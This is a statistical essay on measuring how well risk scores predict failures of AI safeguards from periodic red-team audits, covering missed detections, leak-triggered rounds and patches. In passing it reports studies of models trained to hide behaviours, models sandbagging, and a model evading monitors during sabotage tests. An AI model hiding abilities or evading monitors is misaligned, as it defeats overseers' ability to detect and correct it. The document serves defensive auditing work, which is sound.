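The adjustment can use only recorded information. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* makes a similar point about right censoring, where the plausibility of the independence assumption depends on which characteristics the model includes. If an auditor also tests some developers more often because of their poor reputation, the log has to include that judgement and the analyst has to condition on it too.

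Conditioning also can't supply information the rounds never collected. In the opening example, the 45 low scorers that failed could all have done so before month 5, or all after it. Without an assumption about the shape of the survival curve, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.82.

A British study of ageing shows how to avoid this gap while still concentrating on the people at highest risk. *A semi-competing risks model for data with interval-censoring and informative observation* (Barrett, Siannis and Farewell, 2010) reports that participants with cognitive impairment at the start were scheduled for assessment every one to three years, as was a random sample of the healthy participants. The other healthy participants waited up to eight years. The study's design fixed this schedule in advance, so Barrett and colleagues treat it as non-informative. An auditor could put a random fifth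 of the low scorers on the high scorers' schedule to find out when low scorers fail.

### Rounds triggered by a leak

Sometimes the failure itself prompts a round. A user posts a jailbreak, or a developer notices odd traffic, and the auditor sends testers at once. A hacker's announcement of a jailbreak shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5 could prompt such a round. If testers then break the safeguards at month 4, the record is $(0,4]$, but the failure probably happened close to month 4. An estimator that spreads the probability of failure over all four months places the failure too early.

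Suppose the horizon is month 3, and 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers all have a scheduled round at month 6. Leaks prompt extra rounds at month 4 for 30 of the high scorers and 10 of the low scorers, and testers break the safeguards of all 40. At month 6, testers find no failures in the other 160.

Spreading the 40 failures evenly over $(0,4]$ gives an AUC of 0.65. But whether a deployment had failed by month 3 depends on how long its leak took to surface. If the high scorers' leaks surfaced within days and the low scorers' took two months, only low scorers had failed by month 3, and the AUC is 0.24. If the delays were reversed, the AUC is 0.79. All these cases produce the same intervals, so no calculation based on the intervals can distinguish them. More deployments wouldn't help, because nobody observes the delay between failure and leak for any of them.

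Conditioning on the score doesn't help when suspicion prompts extra rounds, because deployments that have failed are still more likely to get an extra round than others with the same score. The timing of rounds therefore depends on something missing from the records.

Cook and Lawless simulated a similar problem, in which patients visit a clinic more often once their disease has worsened. In one set of simulations, patients passed irreversibly through three stages, and visits prompted by the disease were ten times as frequent in the later stages as in the first. An analysis that ignored the link between disease stage and visits overestimated the rate of the first transition by about 5% and underestimated the rate of the second by about 16%. Even with 1,000 patients per simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the second rate contained the true value in only 0.2% of simulations.

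Modelling the disease and the visits together removed almost all of the bias, but it requires a record of which visits the disease prompted. If nobody has recorded the reason for any visit, the data may not determine the model's parameters. The record can be partial, however. When only a random quarter of patients gave reasons for their visits, the estimates of the two transition rates were almost as precise as with complete information. These results assume that the model has the right form, which analysts can't fully check when they never see the exact dates of transitions.

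Dependence of this kind does not always cause much bias. Cook and Lawless also analysed patients with psoriatic arthritis at a clinic in Toronto. The estimated rate of disease-driven visits rose from 0.30 a year for patients with no damaged joints to 0.50 for those with three or more, which is strong evidence against independence. Yet allowing for this dependence barely changed the estimated rates of joint damage. Only about a third of visits were disease-driven, and their frequency varied much less than in the simulations. In general, frequent scheduled visits limit the bias because they leave less time for a disease-driven visit to come first.

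The clinic had not recorded why patients came, so Cook and Lawless had to guess. They labelled a visit disease-driven if it came more than 18 months after the previous one or if a blood test showed inflammation. An auditor can avoid this guesswork by flagging each triggered round in the log, with the date and nature of the trigger.

Once triggered rounds are flagged, the analyst can reconstruct what the scheduled rounds alone would have shown. If a triggered round at month 4 finds a failure and the next scheduled round is at month 6, the record becomes $(0,6]$ instead of $(0,4]$. A deployment that had failed by month 4 had also failed by month 6, so the later test is unnecessary. A clean triggered round leaves $L$ at the last clean scheduled round. The auditor must still hold every scheduled round for the deployments that had no leak.

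Deleting a triggered round and right-censoring the deployment at its last clean test would be a mistake, since it would remove failures from the data precisely because they had been discovered.

In the example, the wider records give an AUC(6) of 0.66 with no assumption about leaks, because every deployment's status at month 6 is known. Widening the records discards some information, such as that a deployment had failed by month 4. The analyst can still use that information to calculate the lowest and highest possible AUC, because those bounds require no assumption about why a round took place.

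A sensitivity analysis can show how uncertain AUC(3) remains. Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem because participants who left their study might have become impaired afterwards. Their data held no information about one quantity in their model, $k$, so they repeated the analysis with $k$ set to 0.5, 1 and 2. The estimated effects of age and sex changed little, but the estimated share of people who became impaired changed considerably.

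For leaks, the unknown quantity is the share of the 40 failures that were already more than a month old when testers confirmed them at month 4:

| Share of high scorers' failures over a month old | Share of low scorers' failures over a month old | AUC(3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.66 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.73 |

The delay matters a great deal if it differs between the two groups and hardly at all otherwise. If high scorers are mostly famous products with many users, for example, their jailbreaks may become public sooner.

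### Fixed dates and improving attacks

The calendar auditor in the running example of twelve deployments tested them all on the same dates, four months apart. Neither scores nor leaks influenced those dates, but the schedule can still cause problems if attacks improve over time. A deployment's release date determines both its age at each round and which attacks it faces at each age, so age at testing and failure time are then related through the release date.

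In this example, 100 deployments are released on 1 January and 100 on 1 April, with rounds on 1 May and 1 September. On 1 July somebody publishes an attack that immediately breaks half of each group, and there are no other failures. The January deployments that break fail at age 6 months and have the record $(4,8]$. The April deployments that break fail at age 3 months and have the record $(1,5]$.

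The Turnbull estimator, applied to all 200 records together, puts every failure in $(4,5]$, where the two intervals overlap, although no deployment failed at that age. At a horizon of 5 months, 50 deployments from each group therefore count as failed, but only the April ones had failed by then.

If the developer gave the April releases high scores and the January releases low ones, the true AUC(5) would be 0.83. If the scores were reversed, it would be 0.17. The estimate would be 0.50 in both cases.

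The release date is in the records, so the analyst can condition on it as well as on the score. Separate curves for the two groups remove the false peak. Spreading the January failures evenly over $(4,8]$ then gives an AUC of 0.72, while using the attack's publication date gives the correct value of 0.83.

With many release dates, separate curves are impractical, so the analyst has to include calendar time in the model of the hazard. Cook and Lawless allow this because the month is known in advance. But calendar date is always release date plus age. If the hazard changes steadily with all three, the analyst can't tell from the records how much of the change is due to each, and has to assume that one of the trends is absent.

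A simpler option is to limit the study to a period when conditions were fairly stable. Cook and Lawless included only patients diagnosed in 1990 or later, because treatment had been relatively consistent since then. Attack methods may change so quickly that a comparable period for AI deployments lasts only months, which would leave few deployments to study.

Scheduling rounds by deployment age from the start is better. If every deployment has rounds at ages 3 and 6 months, the release date no longer affects the age at testing, and attacks that improve over time can't distort the intervals.

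Attacks that improve over time still affect what the AUC means. The AUC of 0.83 in the example comes entirely from the difference between January and April releases. Releases within each group all have the same score, so the score can't rank them. An auditor should also report the AUC for pairs of deployments released in the same quarter, which shows whether the score does more than reflect the release date.

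### Weighting by the chance of a known status

Wu and Cook's weighting method can handle irregular rounds whose frequency depends on recorded characteristics such as the score or the release date. It keeps only the deployments whose status at the horizon is known, and it counts a failure as four if its status had a one in four chance of being known.

Calculating that chance requires a joint model of the hazard of failure, $h(u \mid x)$, and the rate of rounds, $a(u \mid x)$, for a deployment of age $u$ with characteristics $x$. The rate of rounds may also depend on earlier results, though the notation omits this dependence. A third part of the model covers deployments that leave the study, but the formulas are simpler if none do.

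A deployment that failed before the horizon $t$ has a known status only if a round took place between the failure and $t$. The probability of this is

$$\pi_{\text{failed}}(x) = \int_0^t \Bigl[1 - e^{-\int_u^t a(v \mid x)\,dv}\Bigr] f(u \mid T \le t, x)\,du,$$

where $f$ is the density of the failure time among deployments that failed by $t$. The square bracket is the chance of at least one round between a failure at age $u$ and the horizon.

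A deployment that was sound at $t$ has a known status only if it has another round before it fails and before the study ends at age $B$. The probability is

$$\pi_{\text{sound}}(x) = \int_t^B a(u \mid x)\, e^{-\int_t^u [a(v \mid x) + h(v \mid x)]\,dv}\,du.$$

Each deployment with a known status gets a weight $w_i = 1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ comes from whichever formula applies to that deployment. The AUC is then the same weighted count of pairs as for the mixed-subjects estimator, except that each pair consists of a known failure $i$ and a known survivor $j$ and has weight $w_i w_j$ instead of $p_i(1-p_j)$.

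For example, suppose the score is again useless, the hazard is 0.1 per month at every score, and the horizon is 5 months. Rounds now come at random, on average every two months for systems with high scores and every eight months for those with low scores, and the study has no end date.

| | Chance of known status if failed | Weight | Chance of known status if sound | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
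| High scorers | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Low scorers | 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

With equal numbers of high and low scorers, dropping the undefined deployments without weighting gives an AUC of 0.55, and applying the weights brings it back to 0.50.

Wu and Cook tested the method on simulated samples of 500 subjects, each inspected about ten times on average. The inspection rate depended on two characteristics, one of which also affected the failure time. The horizon was the median failure time.

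| Method | Average error in AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases, unweighted | +0.047 | 0.022 |
| Known cases, weighted | −0.002 | 0.024 |
| Augmented weighting | −0.002 | 0.025 |
| Filling in unknown cases from the failure model | 0.000 | 0.018 |

Weighting removed nearly all of the bias. Filling in the unknown cases, which works like the weights of the mixed-subjects estimator, did even better, but the failure model in the simulation had the correct form. When Wu and Cook spaced inspections more regularly than the inspection model assumed, the weighted AUC was off by about −0.007, still much less than the unweighted error of +0.041.

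The augmented version also uses the deployments with undefined status. With $\Delta_i$ equal to 1 if the status is known and 0 if it is not, deployment $i$ counts as

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\pi_i}\mathbf{1}(T_i \le t) + \Bigl(1 - \frac{\Delta_i}{\pi_i}\Bigr) P(T_i \le t \mid x_i)$$

of a failure, and a matching formula gives its share as a survivor. In many problems an estimator of this type is doubly robust, which means that it converges to the right answer if either the model for the weights or the model for the outcome is correct. Wu and Cook point out that theirs is not. The weights themselves contain the failure model, so an error in that model spoils both parts. A correct failure model does protect the augmented estimate against a wrong model of inspections, but an auditor is likely to be more confident about the inspections than about the failures.

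The method needs the date of every round. Two deployments can have the same record $(4,8]$ even if one had a single clean round before the failure and the other had five, so without those dates the analyst can't estimate how often rounds take place. The method also requires that the rate of rounds depend only on what the records show, so it can't correct for leaks.

There must also be some chance of learning each deployment's status. In the opening example, no round could have shown that a low scorer had failed by month 5, so $\pi_{\text{failed}}$ is zero for low scorers and that group has no known failures to weight.

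On a fixed schedule, the weights depend entirely on the failure model. With rounds at months 2, 4 and 6 and a horizon of 5 months, a failure is known only if it happened by month 4, and a survivor is known only if it lasted past month 6. The two probabilities become

$$\pi_{\text{failed}}(x) = \frac{1 - S(4 \mid x)}{1 - S(5 \mid x)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{sound}}(x) = \frac{S(6 \mid x)}{S(5 \mid x)}.$$

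The rate of rounds drops out, leaving only the survival curve. An auditor who follows a fixed schedule therefore can't use this method to independently check the mixed-subjects estimate, because both rely on the same assumption about when failures happen between rounds.

Scheduled rounds can slip. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that X-rays at the Toronto clinic were due every two years, but their actual timing varied considerably between patients. If red-team rounds slip because the team was overbooked, the variation does no harm and even helps show when failures occurred. If they slip because a developer noticed a problem and asked for more time, the delay depends on a hidden failure, as the timing of a leak-triggered round does.

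An auditor can check the model-based estimate without a failure model by testing a random third of the deployments at exactly the horizon. An ordinary AUC for that third has none of the biases described here. With 60 deployments, it would use only 20 and so be imprecise, but a large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to distrust the model.

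## Rounds that miss failures

Even a round held exactly at the horizon shows whether a deployment has failed only if the testers find every failure that exists. In July 2026, FAR.AI's automated tests found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days after FAR.AI published that result, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone had found one and used it to get help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, and FAR.AI had warned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result was "not a certificate of safety". In an audit log, FAR.AI's tests would have counted as a clean round and set $L$, although the weakness may already have existed.

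If a round can miss an existing failure, $L$ is no longer a true lower limit on the failure time. The upper limit $R$ still holds, because testers can prove a failure by repeating it. How much we can learn from a clean round depends on the detection probability, $d$, which is the chance that a round finds an existing failure.

### Effort and detection

Suppose the time that two testers need to find a certain weakness follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours. A round of $h$ hours then finds it with probability

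$$d(h) = 1 - e^{-h/10}.$$

Testers find the weakness in 39% of 5-hour rounds and 86% of 20-hour rounds. Even if they used the full 20 hours of the earlier hypothetical standard, they would miss about one such failure in seven. Two equally good pairs of testers can get different results on the same deployment, so the standard has to refer to the average time testers would need.

An auditor has to estimate detection separately for each harm category. Davies gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other requests. If we treat these as averages, red-teamers would find 18% of biological weaknesses and nearly all of the others in a one-hour round.

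Weaknesses within a category also differ in how long they take to find. If half take 2 hours on average and half take 18, the overall average is still 10 hours, and a 20-hour round finds 84% of them. But a second 20-hour round finds only 67% of the remaining weaknesses, because the first has already found nearly all the easy ones. An analyst who assumed 84% for both rounds would be too confident in the safeguard after two clean rounds.

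What a round finds depends on the testers' skill and access as well as their hours. FAR.AI found that testers with jailbreaking expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. OpenAI let the UK institute read its safety monitors' reasoning so that testers could find vulnerabilities more efficiently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

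Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much the choice of tool matters. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding one tool changed that rate to between 22.3% and 58.0%, depending on the tool. Hidden loyalties are not safeguard failures, so an auditor can't use these percentages as detection rates for red-team rounds, but they show that two rounds of equal length can have very different detection probabilities if they use different tools.

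Human auditors can also miss a lot. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the team had correctly identified one of the two, but it had missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that hid nothing. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught the one it had missed. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team are too few to estimate detection rates.

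Monitoring between rounds can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. A lack of alerts therefore doesn't prove that safeguards have held.

### What misses do to the AUC

Suppose testers examine 100 deployments at the horizon. Half have failed, and the testers find 60% of the failures, whatever the score. They record 30 failures and 70 survivors, but 20 of those "survivors" have in fact failed. If the true AUC is 0.85, a recorded failure outranks a real survivor 85% of the time but outranks a missed failure only half the time. The recorded AUC is therefore

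$$\frac{50}{70}\times 0.85 + \frac{20}{70}\times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

More generally, if a share $\pi$ of deployments has failed,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{recorded}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUC} - 0.5)\,\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi d}.$$

When only 10% of safeguards have failed, the same detection probability lowers the AUC from 0.85 to 0.84, because few of the safeguards recorded as surviving have actually failed.

The error goes the other way when testers work harder on deployments with high scores. For example, a useless score might rate 100 deployments high and 100 low, with half of each group having failed. Testers spend 23 hours on each high scorer and under four on each low scorer, so they detect failures with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 if finding a failure takes 10 hours on average. They find 45 failures among the high scorers and 15 among the low scorers. The AUC then appears to be 0.68, but all of that apparent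 accuracy comes from how the auditor allocated the hours.

Spending equal red-team hours on each safeguard doesn't guarantee equal detection either. If the score is the success rate of known attacks, a low-scoring safeguard resists most of them, so its remaining weaknesses are probably harder to find. Testers would then miss more failures in low-scoring safeguards than in high-scoring ones, and the score would again seem to predict failures better than it does.

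When misses are unrelated to the score and every deployment has one round at the horizon, an auditor who knows $d$ can reverse the formula. In the first example, with 30% of deployments recorded as failed and a recorded AUC of 0.75, the result depends heavily on $d$:

| Assumed detection probability | Implied share failed | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.85 |
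| 0.5 | 60% | 0.94 |

Below about 0.46 the corrected AUC would exceed 1, which is impossible.

When detection differs by score, the auditor needs a separate detection rate for each group. Dividing 45 by 0.9 and 15 by 0.3 gives 50 failures in each group, and the AUC returns to 0.5. Using the average rate of 0.6 for both groups would give 75 and 25 failures and an AUC of 0.75, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected AUC. An auditor who can't estimate detection by group can at least report how large a difference in detection would explain the result. Here testers found three times as many failures among the high scorers, so a threefold difference would be enough.

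### A likelihood that allows for misses

When there are several rounds, a miss usually delays the discovery of a failure. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* describes the resulting sequence of test results in Alzheimer's research as a run of true negatives, then a run of false negatives, then one true positive. The analyst can't see where the false negatives begin, so the likelihood has to sum over the possible starting points.

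Let the rounds take place at ages $t_1, t_2, \dots$, with $t_0 = 0$, and let round $i$ have detection probability $d_i$. The probability that round $k$ is the first to find a failure is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl[S(t_{j-1}) - S(t_j)\bigr]\; d_k \prod_{i=j}^{k-1} (1-d_i).$$

Each term covers one gap in which the failure could have begun. The factor in square brackets is the probability that it began there, the product is the probability that every round between then and round $k$ missed it, and $d_k$ is the probability that round $k$ found it. With perfect detection, only the term for the last gap remains, and the sum is the usual $S(L) - S(R)$.

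Deployment B was clean at month 3 and failed at month 6. With a hazard of 0.1 per month and a detection probability of 0.6, its record has probability

$$0.26 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.19 \times 0.6 = 0.18.$$

About 35% of this comes from the first term, so there is about a 35% chance that B had already failed when testers passed it at month 3.

If $m$ rounds have all been clean, the probability is

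$$S(t_m) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \bigl[S(t_{j-1}) - S(t_j)\bigr] \prod_{i=j}^{m} (1-d_i).$$

Deployment L, one of the twelve in the running example, was clean at months 3, 6, 9 and 12. On the same assumptions, if only the rounds at months 3 and 6 had been held, there would be an 18% chance that it had failed by month 6. The clean rounds at months 9 and 12 reduce this to 5%. Rounds after the horizon are worth holding because they help confirm earlier clean results.

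Allowing for misses also raises the estimated failure rate. With a detection probability of 0.6, the constant hazard that best fits the twelve deployments is about 0.16 per month, compared with about 0.10 if rounds never miss a failure.

*A Bayesian prevalence-incidence mixture model for screening outcomes with misclassification* (Klausch, Lissenberg-Witte and Coupé, 2024) adds a term for people who already have the disease when screening starts. Among 810 Dutch people with a family history of bowel cancer, the first colonoscopy found growths called adenomas in 20.4%, but the model estimated that 27.4% had one. An auditor who holds a round on release day needs the same term for safeguards that are already broken at release.

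Multiplying the rounds' probabilities in the likelihood assumes that, given the failure time, the result of one round does not affect the chance of a miss in the next. But a team that repeats the same tests each quarter will tend to miss the same failure each time. Detection may also improve with time since the failure, for instance because testers need a few weeks to learn a newly published technique. *Misclassification of current status data* lets the error rate differ in a window around the event, but the analyst must already know the window's width and the error rates inside it.

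To compute an AUC from this likelihood, the analyst replaces each deployment's weight with the fraction of that deployment's sum that comes from failures before the horizon. Yang and colleagues suggest weights of this kind for future work. Their own AUC methods assume that biopsies never miss.

These weights have to depend on the score, because otherwise they again pull the AUC towards 0.5. In the example with a true AUC of 0.85 and a recorded AUC of 0.75, weights that don't depend on the score would count each of the 70 recorded survivors as two-sevenths of a failure, and the corrected AUC would be 0.65. Weights that depend on the score can recover the true AUC of 0.85 if the model used to calculate them is right.

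If the auditors know nothing about detection, clean rounds do not narrow the possible range of the AUC. For the twelve deployments, AUC(6) could be anything from 0.18 to 1, as long as at least one deployment survived. The range would be the same if the auditors had logged only failures.

Missed failures bias estimates less when rounds are frequent and equally likely to catch a failure in any safeguard. Gu, Ma and Balasubramanian (2015), in *Semiparametric time to event models in the presence of error-prone, self-reported outcomes*, simulated 1,000 people who reported on their health at up to eight yearly visits. When reports caught 75% of true cases and gave no false alarms, ignoring the misses biased the estimated effect of a risk factor by at most 2%. When reports caught every case but 25% of reports from healthy people were false alarms, the bias was as large as 90%. Auditors should therefore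 have every break reproduced before recording it as a failure.

### Why the records don't reveal detection

In a single round, the share of deployments that testers break is the share that have failed times the share of those failures that testers find, and the round doesn't measure either factor separately. If testers break 30 of 100 deployments, 30 may have failed and testers may have found them all, or 60 may have failed and testers may have found half. *A note on the catch-up time method* describes the same problem in cancer screening, where the detection rate equals the share of people with the disease times the sensitivity of the test. Separating the two requires data on cancers found between screenings. An audit could use leaked jailbreaks in the same way, if the log shows which ones worked on deployments that had just passed a round.

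When testing stops at a deployment's first detected failure, even a second round doesn't show whether the failures it finds are new or were missed in the first. Suppose testers break 30 deployments at month 3 and another 15 at month 6. If detection is perfect, 30 failed in the first three months and 15 in the next three. If the detection probability is 0.5, 60 failed in the first three months and none afterwards. In that case, the first round found half of the 60, and the second found half of the remaining 30. Both explanations fit the counts exactly.

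Assuming a constant hazard doesn't always help either. If rounds are evenly spaced, a 30% chance of failure in each gap and a 60% chance of detection at each round produce the same pattern of discoveries as a 60% chance of failure and a 30% chance of detection. This is true for any number of rounds, because swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the likelihood.

Klausch and colleagues found that real records can provide little information about the probability of detection. Without prior information about this probability, their model estimated it at 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.94. When they supplied a range of 0.70 to 0.89 from earlier research, the estimate was 0.79 with an interval from 0.69 to 0.88, so the data had hardly narrowed the range.

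Gu and colleagues recommend changing the study design. One option is to keep testing on a fixed schedule after the first positive result, so that a later negative reveals a missed failure. For safeguards, an auditor could send a new team that doesn't know about the earlier break to a deployment whose weakness the developer has not yet fixed. Another option is to give some subjects a perfect test. *An augmented likelihood approach for the Cox proportional hazards model* combines periodic reports with a more reliable assessment of this kind.

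No red-team test is perfect, but several independent pairs of testers can come close. If each pair works for 20 hours and search times average 10 hours, three pairs together would miss only about one failure in 400. The auditor should randomly choose which deployments to test this way, sampling within each score group if detection may depend on the score.

### Planted weaknesses and later retests

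The auditor can measure detection directly by asking a developer to prepare private copies of deployments with a known weakness, such as a safeguard switched off for one harm category. The auditor mixes these with ordinary deployments and doesn't tell the testers which are which.

If testers find 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, the estimated detection probability is 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.81. Across that interval, the corrected AUC in the example with a recorded AUC of 0.75 could be anything from 0.78 to 1, before allowing for sampling error in the AUC itself.

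Repeating a round with the same testers may add no information. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor checked each of 24 medical models three times for a planted flaw. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample was 24 and the interval for the detection rate was 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed in all three runs was the smallest of its type, so planted weaknesses that are more obvious than real ones will make the detection rate look too high.

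How a model acquired a weakness also affects how easy the weakness is to find. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested found up to 87% of behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions, but it was much less helpful with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. If real weaknesses differ from the planted ones in a similar way, the estimate won't apply to them.

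Planting one weakness per copy is also safer. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well AI models find security flaws in code. Llama 3.3 found 94% of flaws when a C file contained one, but 46% when it contained nine. Newer models may do better, but a tester who stops after the first success would still miss the other weaknesses.

An auditor can find missed failures without planting any by retesting old versions. If testers break a deployment at month 6, the auditor can try the same break on an archived copy from month 3. If it works and the technique was already public at month 3, the earlier round missed a failure. If it works but the technique first appeared in month 5, the failure began then and the earlier round was correct. The log therefore has to include the date each technique became available, and the archive has to include the classifiers and other safeguards as well as the model.

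Estimating how many failures earlier red-team rounds missed requires testing old model versions with later techniques. OpenAI already does the reverse, testing new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check whether old weaknesses have returned. Testing old versions will still tend to overestimate the share of failures that the earlier rounds caught, because a failure that every later team also misses is never counted.

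### Two independent teams

Two teams can estimate detection without planted weaknesses. Suppose they test the same 100 deployments without sharing results. One team breaks 30 and the other breaks 20, including 12 that both teams break. Of the 20 deployments that the second team showed to be broken, the first team found 12, so its estimated detection probability is 0.6. Of the first team's 30, the second team found 12, which gives 0.4. The estimated number of failed deployments is

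$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50.$$

The teams broke 38 different deployments between them, so they probably both missed about 12.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. It also gives Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each team's count and to the overlap, then subtracts 1 from the result. Here the estimate is $31 \times 21 / 13 - 1$, or about 49.

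The calculation assumes that each team is as likely to find a failure the other team found as one the other team missed. Suppose 100 deployments have failed, and each team finds 90% of the 50 easy failures and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each team then finds 50 failures, 41 of which the other team also finds. The calculation gives a detection probability of 0.82 and a total of 61 failures, when the true figures are 0.5 and 100.

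Teams with different specialities produce the opposite error. If one team finds 90% of the biological failures and 10% of the cyber failures, and the other does the reverse, each again breaks 50 of 100 failed deployments. They now have only nine in common, so the estimated detection probability is 0.18 and the estimated number of failures is 278. Tools can also specialise sharply. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, an AI agent found everything the scanner had found for some classes of flaw and nothing for others. Estimating each harm category separately reduces this problem.

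A third team can help, but not with failures that none of the teams can find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related estimate based on how many items are found once and how many twice. It warns that such an estimate tends to be too low and covers only items that the same search process could still find.

Counting deployments also avoids having to decide whether two teams found the same weakness. Matching of this kind can be a serious problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. With exact matching of records, the 95% intervals contained the true number in about 95% of simulations. When records were matched by what each action did, that share fell to 40% in one of the two test environments.

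Theodoro also simulated logs that were a fifth more likely to lose an action if another record couldn't show it. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but they were barely wider than before, and an analyst couldn't have detected the problem from the output.

An auditor can check for this kind of error by including planted copies in the two-team exercise. If the teams' overlap on 20 planted copies gives an estimated total of about 20, the method has passed one test. If the estimate is 10 or 50, the auditor shouldn't rely on the method's estimate for the real deployments, where the true number is unknown.

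## Patches, replacements and withdrawals between rounds

Red-team rounds can change the failure times they are meant to measure, because developers act on the findings. If testers discover a narrow jailbreak that is too weak to count as a failure, the developer will usually patch it, and the patch may prevent a failure three months later.

In the earlier example of 200 deployments, 60% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers had failed by month 6, which gave an AUC of 0.71. Suppose those figures describe what happens without patches, and that patching after minor findings halves the high scorers' risk to 30% but leaves the low scorers' risk at 20%. The AUC falls to 0.57, even though the score predicts failures without patches as well as before. If patching cut the high scorers' risk to 10%, the AUC would be 0.40, and the score would appear to predict failures worse than chance.

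A risk score can predict which safeguards get patched even if the developer treats all deployments alike. Testers find more minor weaknesses in fragile safeguards, so the safeguards that a score correctly identifies as fragile will also receive the most patches.

### Accuracy with and without patches

A company choosing between AI products needs the AUC of 0.57 because it wants to know which products will fail under normal maintenance, while a developer deciding where to concentrate its patching needs the AUC of 0.71. If the developer saw only the 0.57 and stopped using the score, it might also stop giving high-scoring products the attention that had kept them safe.

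Drug trials have a similar problem with events that happen to patients after treatment starts, which the ICH E9(R1) trial guideline calls intercurrent events. According to *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, the term covers both events that change what a measurement means and events that prevent the measurement. Patches are the first kind and withdrawals are the second. An audit plan should therefore state which AUC to estimate and how to treat each kind of event.

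The methods already described can estimate the AUC under normal patching from the audit records. The estimate applies only while the patching policy stays the same, so a developer that halves its security team can't rely on last year's figure.

The AUC without patches is harder to estimate because it depends on failures that never happened. Leaving out the patched deployments makes the estimate worse. Suppose testers find minor weaknesses in 50 of the 100 high scorers at month 3. Without patches, all 50 would fail by month 6, as would ten of the other 50. The developer patches all 50 and prevents 30 of the failures, so 30 of the 100 high scorers still fail, which is the 30% risk above. An analyst who drops the patched deployments sees ten failures among the remaining 50 high scorers, or 20%. The low scorers have the same risk, so the AUC is 0.50.

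If the developer had patched only a random half of the 50, the analyst could have counted each of the 25 unpatched ones twice and recovered the AUC of 0.71. But few developers would knowingly leave weaknesses in a public product for a study. A safer way is to keep a private copy of each deployment as it was on release day. Testers then attack both the private copy and the live service at each round, so the analyst can calculate the AUC both without and with patches.

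Testing a frozen copy of each deployment alongside the live version can double the cost of a round, though the auditor could reduce this by freezing only a random sample of deployments within each score group. A frozen copy also has no real users, so it can't reproduce safeguards that depend on live traffic, such as bans on suspicious accounts.

### Failures that vanish before the next round

A patch can also end a failure that nobody has noticed. Suppose testers find no failure at month 3, a new technique breaks the deployment's safeguards in month 4, and a routine update blocks the technique in month 5. Testers find nothing at month 6, so the analyst records the time of first failure as $(6,\infty)$, although it was month 4.

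Extra hours of testing at month 6 would not find the weakness, because the live service no longer has it. Methods for interval-censored data assume that a failure lasts until a round can find it. That assumption is reasonable for advanced liver scarring but not for software that changes every few weeks.

How many failures vanish depends on the gap between rounds. If a failure is equally likely to begin at any time in a gap of $g$ months, and failures last $m$ months on average with an exponential distribution, the chance that one is still present at the next round is

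$$\frac{1-e^{-g/m}}{g/m}.$$

If failures last two months on average, 79% are still present at the next round when rounds are monthly, 52% when quarterly and 32% when half-yearly.

The measured AUC is most distorted when developers fix some deployments faster than others. Suppose rounds are quarterly, and 60 high scorers and 20 low scorers fail between them. Failures last one month on average among the high scorers and four months among the low scorers. Even if testers caught every failure present at a round, they would find only about 19 of the 60 and 14 of the 20, and the AUC would be 0.55 instead of 0.71.

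The remedy is to archive each version that an update replaces and test it at the next round. If testers at month 6 break the version replaced in month 5, using a technique that was public while that version was live, the record becomes $(3,5]$. If they can break neither that version nor the current one, the record stays $(6,\infty)$. A service with weekly updates would have too many versions to test by hand, but the auditor could run known jailbreaks on all of them automatically and have testers examine only a few.

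Developers sometimes find and fix a failure themselves between rounds. Recording these failures without testing archived versions of the other deployments would favour developers who don't look for failures. For failures found after a leak, the earlier remedy was to extend the recorded interval to the next scheduled round. That worked because the scheduled round would have found the failure anyway, but a round can't find a failure that an update has already removed.

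### A new deployment or the same service?

Under the definition used so far, every change to the safeguards ends one deployment and starts another, with its own start time and risk score. This keeps each score matched to the safeguards it describes, but few deployments will last long enough to be useful. If updates come at random intervals averaging three months, only 14% of versions will still be in service after six months, even if none fail. An auditor would have to choose a horizon of a month or two and hold rounds much more often.

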